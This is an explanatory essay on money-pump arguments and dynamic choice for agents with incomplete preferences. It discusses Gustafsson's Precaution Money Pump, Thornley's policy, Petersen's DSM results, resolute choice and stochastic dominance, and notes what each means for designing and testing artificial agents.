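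The agent could also use its starting point to break ties. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes an agent that aims for the best result of the same kind as what it already has. Starting with A, it keeps A in the single-souring tree and trades through B to get A+ in the single-sweetening tree. It passes both trials and gets the dollar that the veto rule misses. But it has to make the second trade as planned, because if it took B as its new starting point, it would stop there.

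Both of these agents stay within the endings that DSM allows. When preferences are transitive and nothing depends on chance, every opportunistic agent does. An opportunistic agent must end with something that isn't strictly worse than any result available at the start, and DSM allows exactly those endings. So in this case a designer can use DSM to set the limits of acceptable behaviour and add further rules for choosing within them.

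Petersen returns to this question in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paper starts from a possible conflict between incomplete preferences and the demand for consistent choice over time, and characterises a "most permissive" preference-based rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. This kind of result concerns how much freedom a rule can leave an agent, whereas the earlier proofs concern whether one particular rule keeps the agent safe.

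## Whether a choice may depend on options already given up

Thornley's policy and DSM both let the agent take account of options it can no longer reach, which stops it from paying for its own egg. Gustafsson denies that rationality could require this. He accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. He uses this principle to build a money pump that forces a loss on agents with preferential gaps.

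### Why the first trade would be the mistake

In the single-souring tree, where the agent can swap A for B and then B for A−, Gustafsson argues that the first swap is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album. Besides Decision-Tree Separability, he relies on three principles:

- Irrationality of Single Sourings: if an agent that knows the tree gives up X for a choice between X− and Y, and then takes X−, that sequence of choices is irrational.
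- Rational Decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. (It can depend on what the agent expects to choose.)

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent makes both swaps. It has given up A and ended with A−, so the sequence is irrational.
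2. If nothing is wrong with its beliefs and preferences, one of the two swaps must be irrational.
3. The second swap is not. At that point the agent can reach only A− and B, and it has a gap between them. By Decision-Tree Separability, the earlier chance to keep A makes no difference.
4. So the first swap is irrational.
5. By Future-Choice Independence, it would be just as irrational if the agent then kept the album.

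The result, which we can call the precaution principle, is that an agent should not give up X for a choice between X− and Y unless it prefers Y to X−. If its strict preferences are transitive and it doesn't prefer Y to X−, it can't prefer Y to X either, so giving up X would risk a loss with no chance of a gain. The cautious form of backward induction applies the same idea to larger trees, though Gustafsson regards the case for it as slightly less conclusive.

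Rabinowicz has challenged Rational Decomposition. He treats a gap as indecision between two complete rankings, one with the album on top and one with it at the bottom. The first ranking supports swapping the egg for the album, and the second supports swapping the album for the egg with $9. Both put A above A−, so the sequence is irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that this agent ignores its own later choice. He adds that even if the agent instead wrongly expects to keep the album, the irrationality of the sequence could never stop it from completing the sequence. This is a difficulty for someone deliberating one choice at a time, but less of one for an engineer, who can examine a whole program and reject it if it could ever produce such a sequence.

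A critic could also block the argument for precaution by rejecting the first principle, much as *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* does when it denies that the losing sequence is any less rational than the others.

### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent that follows the precaution principle keeps A in the single-souring tree, but the Precaution Money Pump makes the same agent pay. It uses two more soured options, A−− (the egg and $8) and B− (the album and $9). The agent has a gap between every egg option and every album option.

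```
node 1: the agent holds A; the dealer offers A−
 ├─ accept → A−
 └─ refuse → node 2: the dealer offers A−−
              ├─ accept → A−−
              └─ refuse → node 3: the dealer offers B
                           ├─ accept → B
                           └─ refuse → node 4: the dealer offers B−

├─ accept → B−

└─ refuse → A
```

By refusing all four offers, the agent would keep its egg and its $10. It reasons backwards instead:

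1. At node 4 it would choose between B− and A. It has a gap between them, so it might take either.
2. At node 3, refusing B could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A, which is not better than B. Caution requires it to accept B.
3. At node 2 it would therefore be choosing between A−− and B. It has a gap between these too, so it might take either.
4. At node 1, refusing A− could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which is not better than A−. Caution requires it to accept A−.

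The agent pays $1 at the first offer and the trading ends. It does this because it might otherwise pay $2 at the second offer, although nothing would force it to.

The order of the first two offers matters. If the dealer opened with A−− and then offered A−, the agent would foresee that refusing the first offer leads to A− or B. Neither is worse than A−−, and A− is better, so the agent would refuse A−−.

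As in the single-souring tree, a wider gap lets the dealer charge more. If the gap remains even when the egg comes with only $5, he can first offer the egg and $6 and then the egg and $5, and the agent pays $4.

Gustafsson also sketches a ruinous version, in which the dealer adds more rounds. Suppose the gap persists for any difference of up to $2 between the egg and the album. The dealer makes four new offers before the original ones: the egg with $7, the egg with $6, the album with $8 and the album with $7. The agent knows that if it refused all four, it would take the egg with $9. It would therefore take the album with $8 rather than risk ending with the album and $7. Knowing this, it takes the egg with $7 rather than risk ending with the egg and $6. It has lost $3, and each further set of four offers costs it another $2.

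#### After a mistake

Backward induction allows the agent to refuse at node 2, and trading would then continue. So the Precaution Money Pump isn't one of those trees in which every recommended move ends the process. Gustafsson nevertheless shows that the agent has to trust itself only as long as it has made no irrational choice. He rules out the later nodes one at a time:

1. Suppose the agent could reach node 4 without a mistake. At node 3 it would still trust itself, and it would see that refusing B risks B− for no gain. Refusing would be a mistake, so it can't reach node 4 without one.
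2. Suppose it could reach node 3 without a mistake. It would accept B there, because refusing leads to node 4. At node 2 it might then take either A−− or B, so refusing at node 1 risks A−− for no gain. That is a mistake too, so it can't reach node 3 without one.
3. Suppose it could reach node 2 without a mistake. It would accept A−− there, because refusing leads to node 3. But then refusing A− at node 1 means getting A−−, which is worse.

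So refusing the first offer is itself a mistake, and the agent has to pay.

#### From the pump to completeness

Precaution now requires the cautious agent to take A−, but the Principle of Unexploitability forbids it to pay for an egg it could have kept, so it must violate one of them. According to Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational in every situation if some possible situation forces an agent who has them to violate a requirement of rationality. He concludes that rational preferences have no gaps.

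The argument also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so a gap that survives a souring of the egg also survives some souring of the album. Gustafsson finds this plausible because whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both sides. But an artificial agent's gaps might not be symmetrical. Suppose it prefers the egg with $10 to the album with any smaller sum, but still has a gap between the album with $10 and the egg with $8. At node 4 it would keep A. Refusing at node 2 would then lead to A or B, so it would refuse A−−, and for the same reason it would refuse A− at node 1. A tester therefore has to sour both options before concluding that an agent is vulnerable to this pump.

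The step at node 3 can be disputed. An agent that refuses B and then takes B− has the album but a dollar less than it could have had. Yet it never owned the album, and walking away would have left it with the egg, so it hasn't paid for something it could have kept. The sequence is still irrational under the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which, as Gustafsson notes, applies whichever option the agent would get by walking away. This is compatible with his view that forgoing a sure benefit need not be irrational, because his example of such a case depends on an endless series of offers. But a reader who accepts only that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept can reject the prediction that the agent would accept B.

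The pump then fails. If the agent might refuse B, it could end with A after refusing the first two offers. A is better than both A− and A−−, and none of the other outcomes it might reach is worse than either. Caution now requires it to refuse both offers.

### The same preferences with other ways of choosing

The cautious agent's preferences are strongly acyclic, but Petersen's Proposition 1 doesn't apply to it, because the proposition covers only agents that consider one offer at a time. Such an agent refuses A− and A−− because each is worse than the A it holds. It may then accept or refuse any of the album offers, because it has a gap between A and each of them.

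| Way of choosing | Possible endings in the Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|
| Cautious backward induction | A− |
| Strong maximality, one offer at a time | A, B, B− |
| Veto rule | A |
| Thornley's policy, looking back and ahead | A, B |
| DSM | A, B |

All five agents have the same preferences, but only the first has to pay. The short-sighted agent isn't opportunistic, since it may end with B− when it could have had B. If it tosses a fair coin at each gap, this happens in a quarter of runs, and it misses out on an average of $250 over 1,000 runs. The cautious agent pays $1,000.

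Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends on both its preferences and how it chooses. A designer who wants to keep the gaps in those preferences should not combine them with cautious backward induction.

### Knowing how one will break the tie

Precaution seems pointless if the agent knows what it will do at a gap. Suppose it always takes an album over an egg when it prefers neither. It can then safely give up A in the single-souring tree, because it knows it will keep the album.

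Gustafsson answers that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so its premises are as plausible for an agent that is certain of its later choice as for one that isn't. He suspects that the objection is appealing because of a different claim, that an agent with a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it. If that claim were true, taking A− at node 2 would be irrational, which would block the argument. But he says the claim conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, so the dispute depends on whether that principle is correct.

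This reply defends the derivation, but it has the odd result that an agent certain to keep the album must still refuse it to avoid a loss the agent knows will not happen. An engineer who can read the program's tie-breaking rule has no reason to build in that refusal.

When the rule is known, ordinary backward induction is enough to predict the outcome of the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that always favours the album would take B− at node 4, so it would accept B at node 3. It therefore refuses the first two offers and ends with B. An agent that always favours the egg refuses everything and keeps A.

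But not every known rule is safe. Suppose the agent accepts any offer that is neither better nor worse than what it would get by refusing.

1. At node 4 it would accept B−.
2. At node 3 it would accept B, which is better than B−.
3. At node 2 it would accept A−−, since it has a gap between A−− and B.
4. At node 1 it accepts A−, which is better than A−−.

This agent loses a dollar every time without using any precaution principle.

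Suppose the agent knows only that it would take A at node 4 with a probability of 99% and B− with a probability of 1%. If it were indifferent between A and B, the small chance of B− would plausibly make B the better choice at node 3. This doesn't follow if the agent has a gap between A and B. In the committee of two subagents described earlier, the member who favours the egg could well prefer a 99% chance of it to getting the album for certain, in which case the committee wouldn't rank B above refusing. Caution at node 3 is therefore an extra rule about how to choose, which the agent's preferences between lotteries needn't support.

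### Keeping to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to keep its egg, and then do so. This is resolute choice, and it would protect even the professor with circular preferences from the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. At the last offer, the professor would keep the full professorship even though they prefer the assistant post. Gustafsson objects that the professor's preferences should already include everything they care about, so acting against them is irrational. The plan looked better than having no plan when the professor made it, but they no longer face that choice.

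The professor might instead change their preferences to suit the plan. Gustafsson takes this to support the argument, since the professor had to give up the original preferences to avoid the loss. An agent with gaps might seem easier to defend, because it could wait to form a preference until it first has to compare the egg with the album. Gustafsson replies that a comparison not yet made is not a gap. He compares the agent to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without having stored it. An agent has a gap only if, after comparing two options, it would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

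A third possibility is that making the plan leaves the professor unable to depart from it. People can usually depart from their plans, though a machine could be locked into one. But if locking oneself in is possible, it is another option at node 1 and belongs in the tree. Someone could then charge for that option, and if the price were high enough, the professor would be left with the original offers. The same applies to changing one's preferences.

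In two further versions, the agent cares about sticking to its plans or about not being exploited. The first adds a second-order preference for steadfastness to the agent's ordinary preferences. Gustafsson answers that its overall preferences should already include any such preference. The second redescribes the outcomes to include whether the agent stuck to its plan or was exploited. He thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply when the agent has to carry it out.

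#### The Conservative Approach

The sixth version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, is the one that matters for gaps. Under it, an agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers to leave it. This doesn't help the professor, who would prefer to leave the plan at the last offer. But an agent with the egg and the album can adopt the plan of keeping A. At node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump, it doesn't prefer B− to A, so it keeps A. If it foresees this, it can safely refuse all the earlier offers.

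The approach never makes such an agent act against its preferences if no chance is involved and its first plan leads to a result that it ranks below no other available result. Any result it can reach later was already available at the start, so it ranks none of them above the planned one.

Gustafsson replies by asking why the agent at node 4 should care about its plan. It never preferred the plan leading to A over the plan leading to B−. Presumably it ruled out B− at the start only because it could have had B instead. B is no longer available at node 4, so that reason no longer applies, and he sees nothing irrational in taking B−. Taking B− would make the earlier refusal of B look foolish, but the agent can't undo that refusal.

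This shows that the agent has no reason to avoid B−, but it has no reason to avoid A either. An agent that must choose across a gap has to decide somehow, and consulting an old plan is no worse than tossing a coin. Gustafsson accepts that following the Conservative Approach doesn't in itself conflict with Decision-Tree Separability. The conflict arises only if rationality requires the approach, so that leaving the plan would be irrational.

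Gustafsson needs to exclude only that stronger claim, since taking B− is then not irrational and the argument for precaution succeeds. But his principles also imply, strangely, that a machine that always keeps to its plans, and knows that it does, chooses irrationally at the first offer in the Precaution Money Pump, even though it keeps its egg and its $10. He would blame the gap in the machine's preferences, because an agent with complete and transitive preferences could keep the money without violating any of his principles.

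### Sunk costs

Decision-Tree Separability gets much of its appeal from the familiar advice to ignore sunk costs. Once the agent has swapped its egg for the album, it can no longer keep A, whatever it does next. Gustafsson says that the loss of this option shouldn't guide the agent's choice between A− and B. He adds that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily for something one can no longer have for free.

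Gustafsson applies the same point to forward induction, a method in which the agent assumes that its past choices were rational. Giving up A was rational only if the agent would then keep the album, so by this method it should keep it. Gustafsson asks why it should matter to the agent now whether its earlier choice was rational. Past choices can help predict later ones, but the agent has no choices left after this one.

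The comparison with sunk costs has a limit, though. Someone who sits through a dull concert because the ticket was expensive gives up an evening they would have enjoyed more. The agent that keeps the album because it once gave up A sacrifices nothing, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. So looking back across a gap can be criticized as arbitrary, but it doesn't make the agent worse off.

The economist Mark Machina has a well-known example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once we describe them separately, the choice depends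 only on what the mother can still bring about. This seems right for the mother, but it can't explain why an agent should avoid A−, unless the agent also cares how it came to have the egg.

Gustafsson attributes to Johanna Thoma the deeper objection that money-pump arguments may combine two standards that don't belong together. Backward induction judges each choice by what the agent can get from that point on, but to judge that the agent has lost something, we compare the result with what it could have had at the start. An agent that cares only about the options still open has no reason to accept the second standard, and one that cares about the original options has no reason to accept the first. Gustafsson replies that an agent can accept both, because they never conflict for agents that obey expected utility theory. If other preferences bring the standards into conflict, he takes that as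 evidence against those preferences. This reply works only for someone who already finds both standards compelling. Thoma's target is also a stronger principle than Gustafsson's, which forbids only paying for what one could have kept by walking away.

### A norm of rationality and a design choice

Thornley and Gustafsson argued about this in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the post in which Thornley defends his policy. Gustafsson identified the policy with the Conservative Approach and said that his book had already answered it. The two rules are similar, but the Conservative Approach holds the agent to one plan, while Thornley's policy requires no plan and forbids only options worse than something the agent has turned down. If the agent planned to take the album but refused it by accident, the Conservative Approach would no longer restrict the choice between A and B−,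 but Thornley's policy would still exclude B−.

Thornley replied that he and Gustafsson were asking different questions. Gustafsson's principle concerns which choices are rational, but an argument about what advanced AI will do needs a different principle, which Thornley calls Decision-Tree Separability*. It is the claim that advanced artificial agents will not in fact be disposed to choose differently because of parts of the tree they can no longer reach. Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no reason to rule out A− at the second choice, since he needed only the claim that it might do so anyway.

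Gustafsson objected that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent with complete preferences avoids them too. This is true and matters to anyone deciding from scratch how to build an agent, but it matters less to a designer who wants gaps in an agent's preferences for another reason, such as keeping it from interfering with its shutdown button. The objection also doesn't restore the prediction that advanced agents will have complete preferences, because we can't tell from the pressure to avoid losses which of the two ways of avoiding them an agent will end up with.

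Gustafsson also asked why artificial agents should be less likely than others to consider only the consequences still open to them. Thornley pointed out that most people don't choose that way, and that machines could be better than people at remembering what they have turned down. Gustafsson answered that many people may be irrational. Again they were defending different claims, since an irrational disposition can still be common, and an engineer can deliberately build it into a machine.

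The same ambiguity affects a complaint in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, which treats Decision-Tree Separability as the critical assumption behind the pumps. Gustafsson says he doesn't doubt the agent's memory. An agent that remembers all its past choices could still obey his principle by treating them as irrelevant to what it should do now. To make DSM or Thornley's policy work, an engineer therefore has to give the program both a record of its past choices and a rule that makes its current choice depend on that record.

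*On Money-Pump Arguments* contains a more radical objection, that Decision-Tree Separability is false even as a principle of rationality. The objection appeals to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt from the beginning. For example, a driver who is good at reading people might give a stranded traveller a lift only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason never gets the lift.

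The example shows that an agent can lose a great deal by considering only the options still open. In the money pumps, however, the dealer's offers don't depend on predictions about the agent, so looking back doesn't bring this benefit. A defender of Decision-Tree Separability could also say that the traveller was rational to become the sort of person who pays, but that the payment itself was irrational. An engineer building the traveller doesn't have to settle whether paying is rational, because a traveller that would pay gets home.

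Relying on looking back is risky in practice because the agent loses its record of rejected options if the program restarts between offers or hands the task to another program without its history. If this happens after the first swap in the single-souring tree, the agent may go on to take A−, even though its preferences and its rule haven't changed. Testers should therefore include runs with an interruption between the first and second offers, and designers should pass on the list of rejected options with the task.

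## Looking ahead, with and without chance

An agent that looks ahead still has to decide how far to trust its own later choices. There are three standard ways of planning, and an agent with gaps can act differently under each:

- Naive choice: at every node, the agent picks a plan that looks best from there and takes its next step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan.
- Sophisticated choice: the agent predicts what it would choose later and picks the best of what those predictions leave open.
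- Resolute choice: the agent picks a plan once and carries it out, even if it would rather do something else when the time comes.

(Naive choice isn't short-sighted choice, which treats each offer as the last. A naive agent sees the whole tree but doesn't ask whether it will change its mind.)

In the single-souring tree, the agent can keep A (the egg and $10) or swap it for B (the album and $10), and after a swap it can trade B for A− (the egg and $9). Suppose it compares plans by strong maximality. At node 1 it rejects the plan that leads to A−, because A is better. A resolute agent therefore ends with A or B. A naive agent may set out for B but then plan afresh at node 2 and take A−. A sophisticated agent has to predict its choice at node 2 before it can decide at node 1, and it can't do so from its preferences alone.

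### Splitting the tree at a tie

Backward induction can't proceed here because the gap between A− and B leaves no definite prediction to replace node 2. Indifference also leaves the prediction open, but this is usually harmless. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences is indifferent between two outcomes, both compare in the same way with everything else. With a gap, the replacement matters, because swapping at node 1 is worse than keeping A if A− replaces node 2, but not if B does.

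Gustafsson's cautious backward induction keeps both possibilities in play and avoids the risk. Rabinowicz proposed a different remedy in 1995, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls the splitting procedure:

1. At a tie, make one copy of the tree for each tied option, and assume in each copy that the agent would choose that option.
2. Solve every copy by backward induction, splitting again at any further tie.
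3. Compare the solutions and adopt one of the best.

In one copy of the single-souring tree, the agent would take A− at node 2, so node 1 is a choice between A and A−, and the solution is A. In the other copy, the agent would take B at node 2, so node 1 is a choice between A and B. That is another gap, so this copy splits again and gives both A and B as solutions. Neither is worse than the other, so the agent may keep its egg or go for the album, and it never plans to end with A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, where the cautious agent loses a dollar, splitting also leaves only A and B.

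The procedure lets the agent decide in advance what it will do at a gap. According to Petersen, Rabinowicz's idea is that such an agent follows its plan unless it has "a positive reason for deviation". At node 2 it has no such reason, because it doesn't prefer A− to B. But it has to remember its plan. If it reran the procedure at node 2 on only the rest of the tree, it would find A− and B tied and might take A−.

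### Where splitting goes wrong

Splitting doesn't always protect an agent that uses plain strong maximality (Petersen's Proposition 4). A small example shows why. A professor prefers the full professorship to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant post, but has a preferential gap between the full professorship and the assistant post.

```
node 1
 ├─ take the assistant post
 └─ go on → node 2: choose full or associate
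```

At node 2 the professor would choose the full professorship, so backward induction replaces the node with that outcome. The choice at node 1 is then between the assistant and full professorships, and the professor may take either because of the preferential gap between them. If they take the assistant professorship, they miss the associate professorship, which they prefer to it and could have had by continuing to node 2.

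Backward induction eliminated the associate post at node 2, before comparing it with the assistant post. In a choice among all three posts, strong maximality would have rejected the assistant post. This is the failure of Set Expansion described earlier. Strong maximality allows both the full and assistant posts when they are the only options, but adding the associate post excludes only the assistant post. Backward induction compares a few options at a time, so it can miss such exclusions.

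The professor's strict preferences aren't transitive. If they were, the professor would prefer the full professorship to the assistant post, and dropping the associate post would do no harm. So in trees without chance, a designer whose agent has transitive preferences can use splitting with plain strong maximality. For other strongly acyclic agents, Petersen uses DSM, which compares each plan with every plan available at the node. At node 1, these include the associate post, which the professor prefers to the assistant post but would never end up choosing.

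### What Petersen proves

All the results in the table assume that the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic and stay fixed, and that it knows the tree.

| Result | Planning and rule | What can happen in the tree | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 | naive, DSM | no chance | the agent can reach every strongly maximal ending and no others |
| Proposition 3 | naive, DSM | chance events whose probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after them | acceptable plans stay acceptable, and any continuation that is acceptable later belonged to a plan that was acceptable earlier |
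| Proposition 4 | sophisticated with splitting, plain strong maximality | no chance | none: the agent may miss a sure gain |
| Proposition 5 | sophisticated with splitting, DSM | no chance | the agent reaches a strongly maximal ending |
| Proposition 6 | sophisticated, DSM | chance events of any kind | the agent carries out only strongly maximal feasible plans |

The results about chance also assume that the agent values gambles in a way that a set of functions can represent. Petersen takes this representation of incomplete preferences from a theorem of Bradley's. When the agent's probabilities are precise, these are utility functions, and X ≿ Y holds if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Each function corresponds to one subagent in the committee, with its preferences now expressed as numbers. For the egg and the album, suppose the set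 contains two functions, u₁ and u₂. Both count each dollar as 1, but u₁ adds 100 for the egg and u₂ adds 100 for the album.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (the egg and $11) | 111 | 11 |
| A (the egg and $10) | 110 | 10 |
| B+ (the album and $11) | 11 | 111 |
| B (the album and $10) | 10 | 110 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree about A+ and B, so the agent has a gap there.

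Expected utility makes planning under chance manageable because it splits neatly at every event. For a plan p and an event E:

EU(p) = P(E) · EU(p if E happens) + P(not E) · EU(p if it doesn't)

Suppose the agent adopts p, E happens, and a different continuation now has higher expected utility under every utility function. Then a plan containing that continuation would have had higher expected utility under every function from the start, and the agent would have rejected p. So the agent never comes to prefer abandoning a plan that was acceptable at the start.

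The argument assumes that P(E) stays the same when the agent changes what it will do after E. This assumption fails for the stranded traveller described earlier, who gets a lift only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay on arrival. A naive traveller plans to pay but would drop the plan once in town, so the driver leaves without them. Petersen points out that naive choice has this limitation for agents with complete preferences too.

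Proposition 6 covers such cases, but its guarantee concerns only feasible plans. For a sophisticated agent, a plan is feasible only if the agent would carry it out. Once in town, the traveller would rather keep the money, so the plan to pay isn't feasible. They choose the best remaining plan and stay by the road.

A choice rule is subtree perfect if its solution for a whole decision tree agrees, within each subtree, with its solution for that subtree alone. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) examines many rules for this property. Almost no rule except maximising expected utility has it in general, though others can have it under restrictions on the trees or the rule. DSM lacks it, because at node 2 of the single-souring tree it allows A− or B when given only that node, but only B when given the whole tree.

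### The price of resolute choice

A resolute traveller pays and gets home. Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen introduced, makes invulnerability easy to guarantee, because the agent never carries out a plan that it ranked below another at the start. Petersen leaves out the formal derivation for this reason. But the agent may have to act against a preference it has at the time. In town, the traveller would rather keep the money but has to hand it over.

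If an agent with gaps in its preferences values gambles by a set of expected-utility functions, it rarely has to act against its preferences to keep to a plan. By the argument about P(E), it never prefers to leave a plan that was acceptable at the start, unless the plan itself affects what happens. Outside that exception, keeping to the plan only settles choices where the agent prefers neither option.

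Where resolute choice does require acting against a preference, Gustafsson objects that doing so is irrational. By his reasoning, the traveller had a good reason to adopt the plan of paying, but once in town, the traveller can keep the money without being left by the road.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats the difficulty as practical. He pictures the agent as a series of selves, each controlling one choice, and asks why the later selves should obey the first. He suggests that they may cooperate more easily than separate people, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. If the agent is a program, its designer can also make the later selves obey.

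The other practical difficulty is the amount of computation, because the agent has to compare whole plans. Suppose it makes five successive two-way choices, with a coin toss after each of the first four. Backward induction can work through the 341 choice nodes one at a time, but there are 2³¹ plans to compare, or about two billion.

Jaffray therefore looks for weaker forms of cooperation. In the one he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only that its moves will each belong to at least one undominated strategy, where a strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better. This stops the agent from paying to return to a position it has already been in, or from paying to avoid free information. But the moves may come from different undominated strategies, and Jaffray gives an example in which they combine into a dominated one.

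### What counts as a sure loss when endings are lotteries

Without chance, an agent suffers a sure loss if it ends with something it ranks below an option it could have kept. When plans lead to lotteries, "worse" can mean at least three things:

- Worse in every state: however the chance events turn out, the agent would have preferred the result of the other plan.
- Worse by stochastic dominance: the other plan gives better chances of preferred outcomes, though not necessarily in the same states. More exactly, for every outcome X, the other plan is at least as likely to lead to something at least as preferred as X, and for some X it is more likely.
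- Merely dispreferred: the agent ranks the other lottery higher, whatever its reason.

These can differ even when only money is at stake. Francis and Gustafsson (*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, 2025) compare a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails with one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less if the coin lands tails, but it stochastically dominates the second because it gives even chances of $4 and $2 rather than of $3 and $1.

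Gaps widen the difference. In cases of "opaque sweetening", which Caspar Hare introduced, an agent chooses between two tickets like these:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened ticket gives the same chances of an egg or an album, with an extra dollar either way, so it stochastically dominates the plain one. But the agent has gaps between A and B+ and between B and A+. However the coin lands, the plain ticket gives something no worse than what the sweetened ticket would have given.

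An agent can also disprefer a lottery that is not stochastically dominated. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a fifty-fifty gamble between one that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have gaps between all three packages but still prefer the certain one to the gamble, because the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days.

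#### Whether the agent must prefer the sweetened ticket

With the utilities given above, the sweetened ticket has an expected utility of 61 under both functions, and the plain ticket has 60. An agent of the kind Petersen describes must therefore prefer the sweetened ticket. Some philosophers disagree because they accept Statewise Maximality, on which an agent needn't prefer one gamble to another if it is certain not to prefer the first one's outcome to the second's.

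One argument for this appeals to deference. The agent knows that if it saw how the coin landed, it wouldn't prefer what the sweetened ticket gives, so it may adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that we can't defer to our better-informed selves about everything. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows it won't be indifferent between the results once it sees the coin, but it should be indifferent between the tickets now.

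Another argument is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, and the sweetened ticket is certain not to lead to a preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the agent has reasons for valuing the outcomes and can weigh those reasons separately. Both tickets give the same chance of an egg and the same chance of an album, so they differ only in the money, which is a reason to prefer the sweetened ticket.

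Their positive argument uses the idea of coin-flip indifference. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if it doesn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. Surely it is coin-flip indifferent between an egg and nothing, and between an album and nothing, since these pairs are easy to compare. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
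|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | egg | album | nothing |
| G₂ | nothing | album | egg |
| G₃ | album | nothing | egg |
| G₄ | album | egg | nothing |

1. Each gamble differs from the next only by exchanging "nothing" with an egg or an album between two states. By the Sure-Thing Principle, which tells the agent to ignore states where two gambles give the same result, it is indifferent between neighbouring gambles.
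2. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄.
3. These two agree in state 3. Leaving that state out, they differ only in which state gives the egg and which the album. So the agent is coin-flip indifferent between egg and album too.
4. It is therefore indifferent between the plain ticket and its mirror image, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened ticket is better than the mirror image in both states, so the agent prefers it to the plain ticket.

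The weak point is the Sure-Thing Principle, which some theories of choice under risk reject. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to be wary of principles of this kind when preferences have gaps. A consumer has no preference between keeping their fruit and making either of two trades, one that gives them four apples for two oranges and another that gives them four oranges for two apples. On average, a fifty-fifty lottery between the trades gains them one apple and one orange, which they would like. But the lottery will result in only one of the trades, and they prefer neither to what they have.

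Lederman turns this thought into an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman shows that the axiom conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and builds a theory without independence. Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance, so someone who accepts the axiom can still insist on the sweetened ticket, since A+ is better than A. But the axiom rules out a strict preference for the certain job over the gamble. Francis and Gustafsson reject it for the same reason they reject Statewise Maximality, because it depends only on how whole outcomes rank and not on what makes them attractive.

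#### A loss that no single trade reveals

The choice of standard affects how much money an agent can lose. Suppose the agent holds the sweetened ticket, and after the toss a dealer offers to swap its prize. If the coin lands heads, he offers A in exchange for B+, and if it lands tails, he offers B in exchange for A+. The agent has a gap between the two prizes each time, so it may accept. If it always accepts, then over 1,000 tosses it gives away about as many eggs and albums as it receives, but ends up $1,000 poorer. It never swapped a prize for one it ranked lower, so a tester who looks only for losses in particular states will find nothing wrong.

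A comparison of plans finds the fault:

| Plan | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 61 | 61 |
| Swap only after heads | 110.5 | 10.5 |
| Swap only after tails | 10.5 | 110.5 |
| Always swap | 60 | 60 |

Strong maximality rejects only the plan of always swapping. An agent that adopts one of the other plans and keeps to it is safe, but Proposition 3 doesn't guarantee safety for an agent that chooses again after the toss. Acceptable plans stay acceptable under DSM, so the agent may be disposed to swap after heads, as one acceptable plan prescribes, and also after tails, as another does. Together these dispositions amount to the rejected plan. Jaffray's justifiable choice has the same weakness.

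The agent should therefore settle its ties before the toss, and not at random each time. If it picks one of the three acceptable plans at random in every round, it still loses about 33 cents a round on average and has no more control over its prize than if it had never swapped. With a fixed rule, such as always ending with the egg, it at least gets some control over its prize in exchange for the money.

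### When the agent doesn't maximise expected utility

Petersen's guarantees can fail for an agent that values gambles in another way. Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump shows how, using the preferences mentioned earlier. The agent prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

No utility function allows both preferences. If u($1M) > ½u($3M) + ½u($0), then multiplying both sides by ⅔ and adding ⅓u($0) gives

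⅔u($1M) + ⅓u($0) > ⅓u($3M) + ⅔u($0)

which is the opposite of the other preference. A set of utility functions doesn't allow them either, since the same reasoning applies to each function in it.

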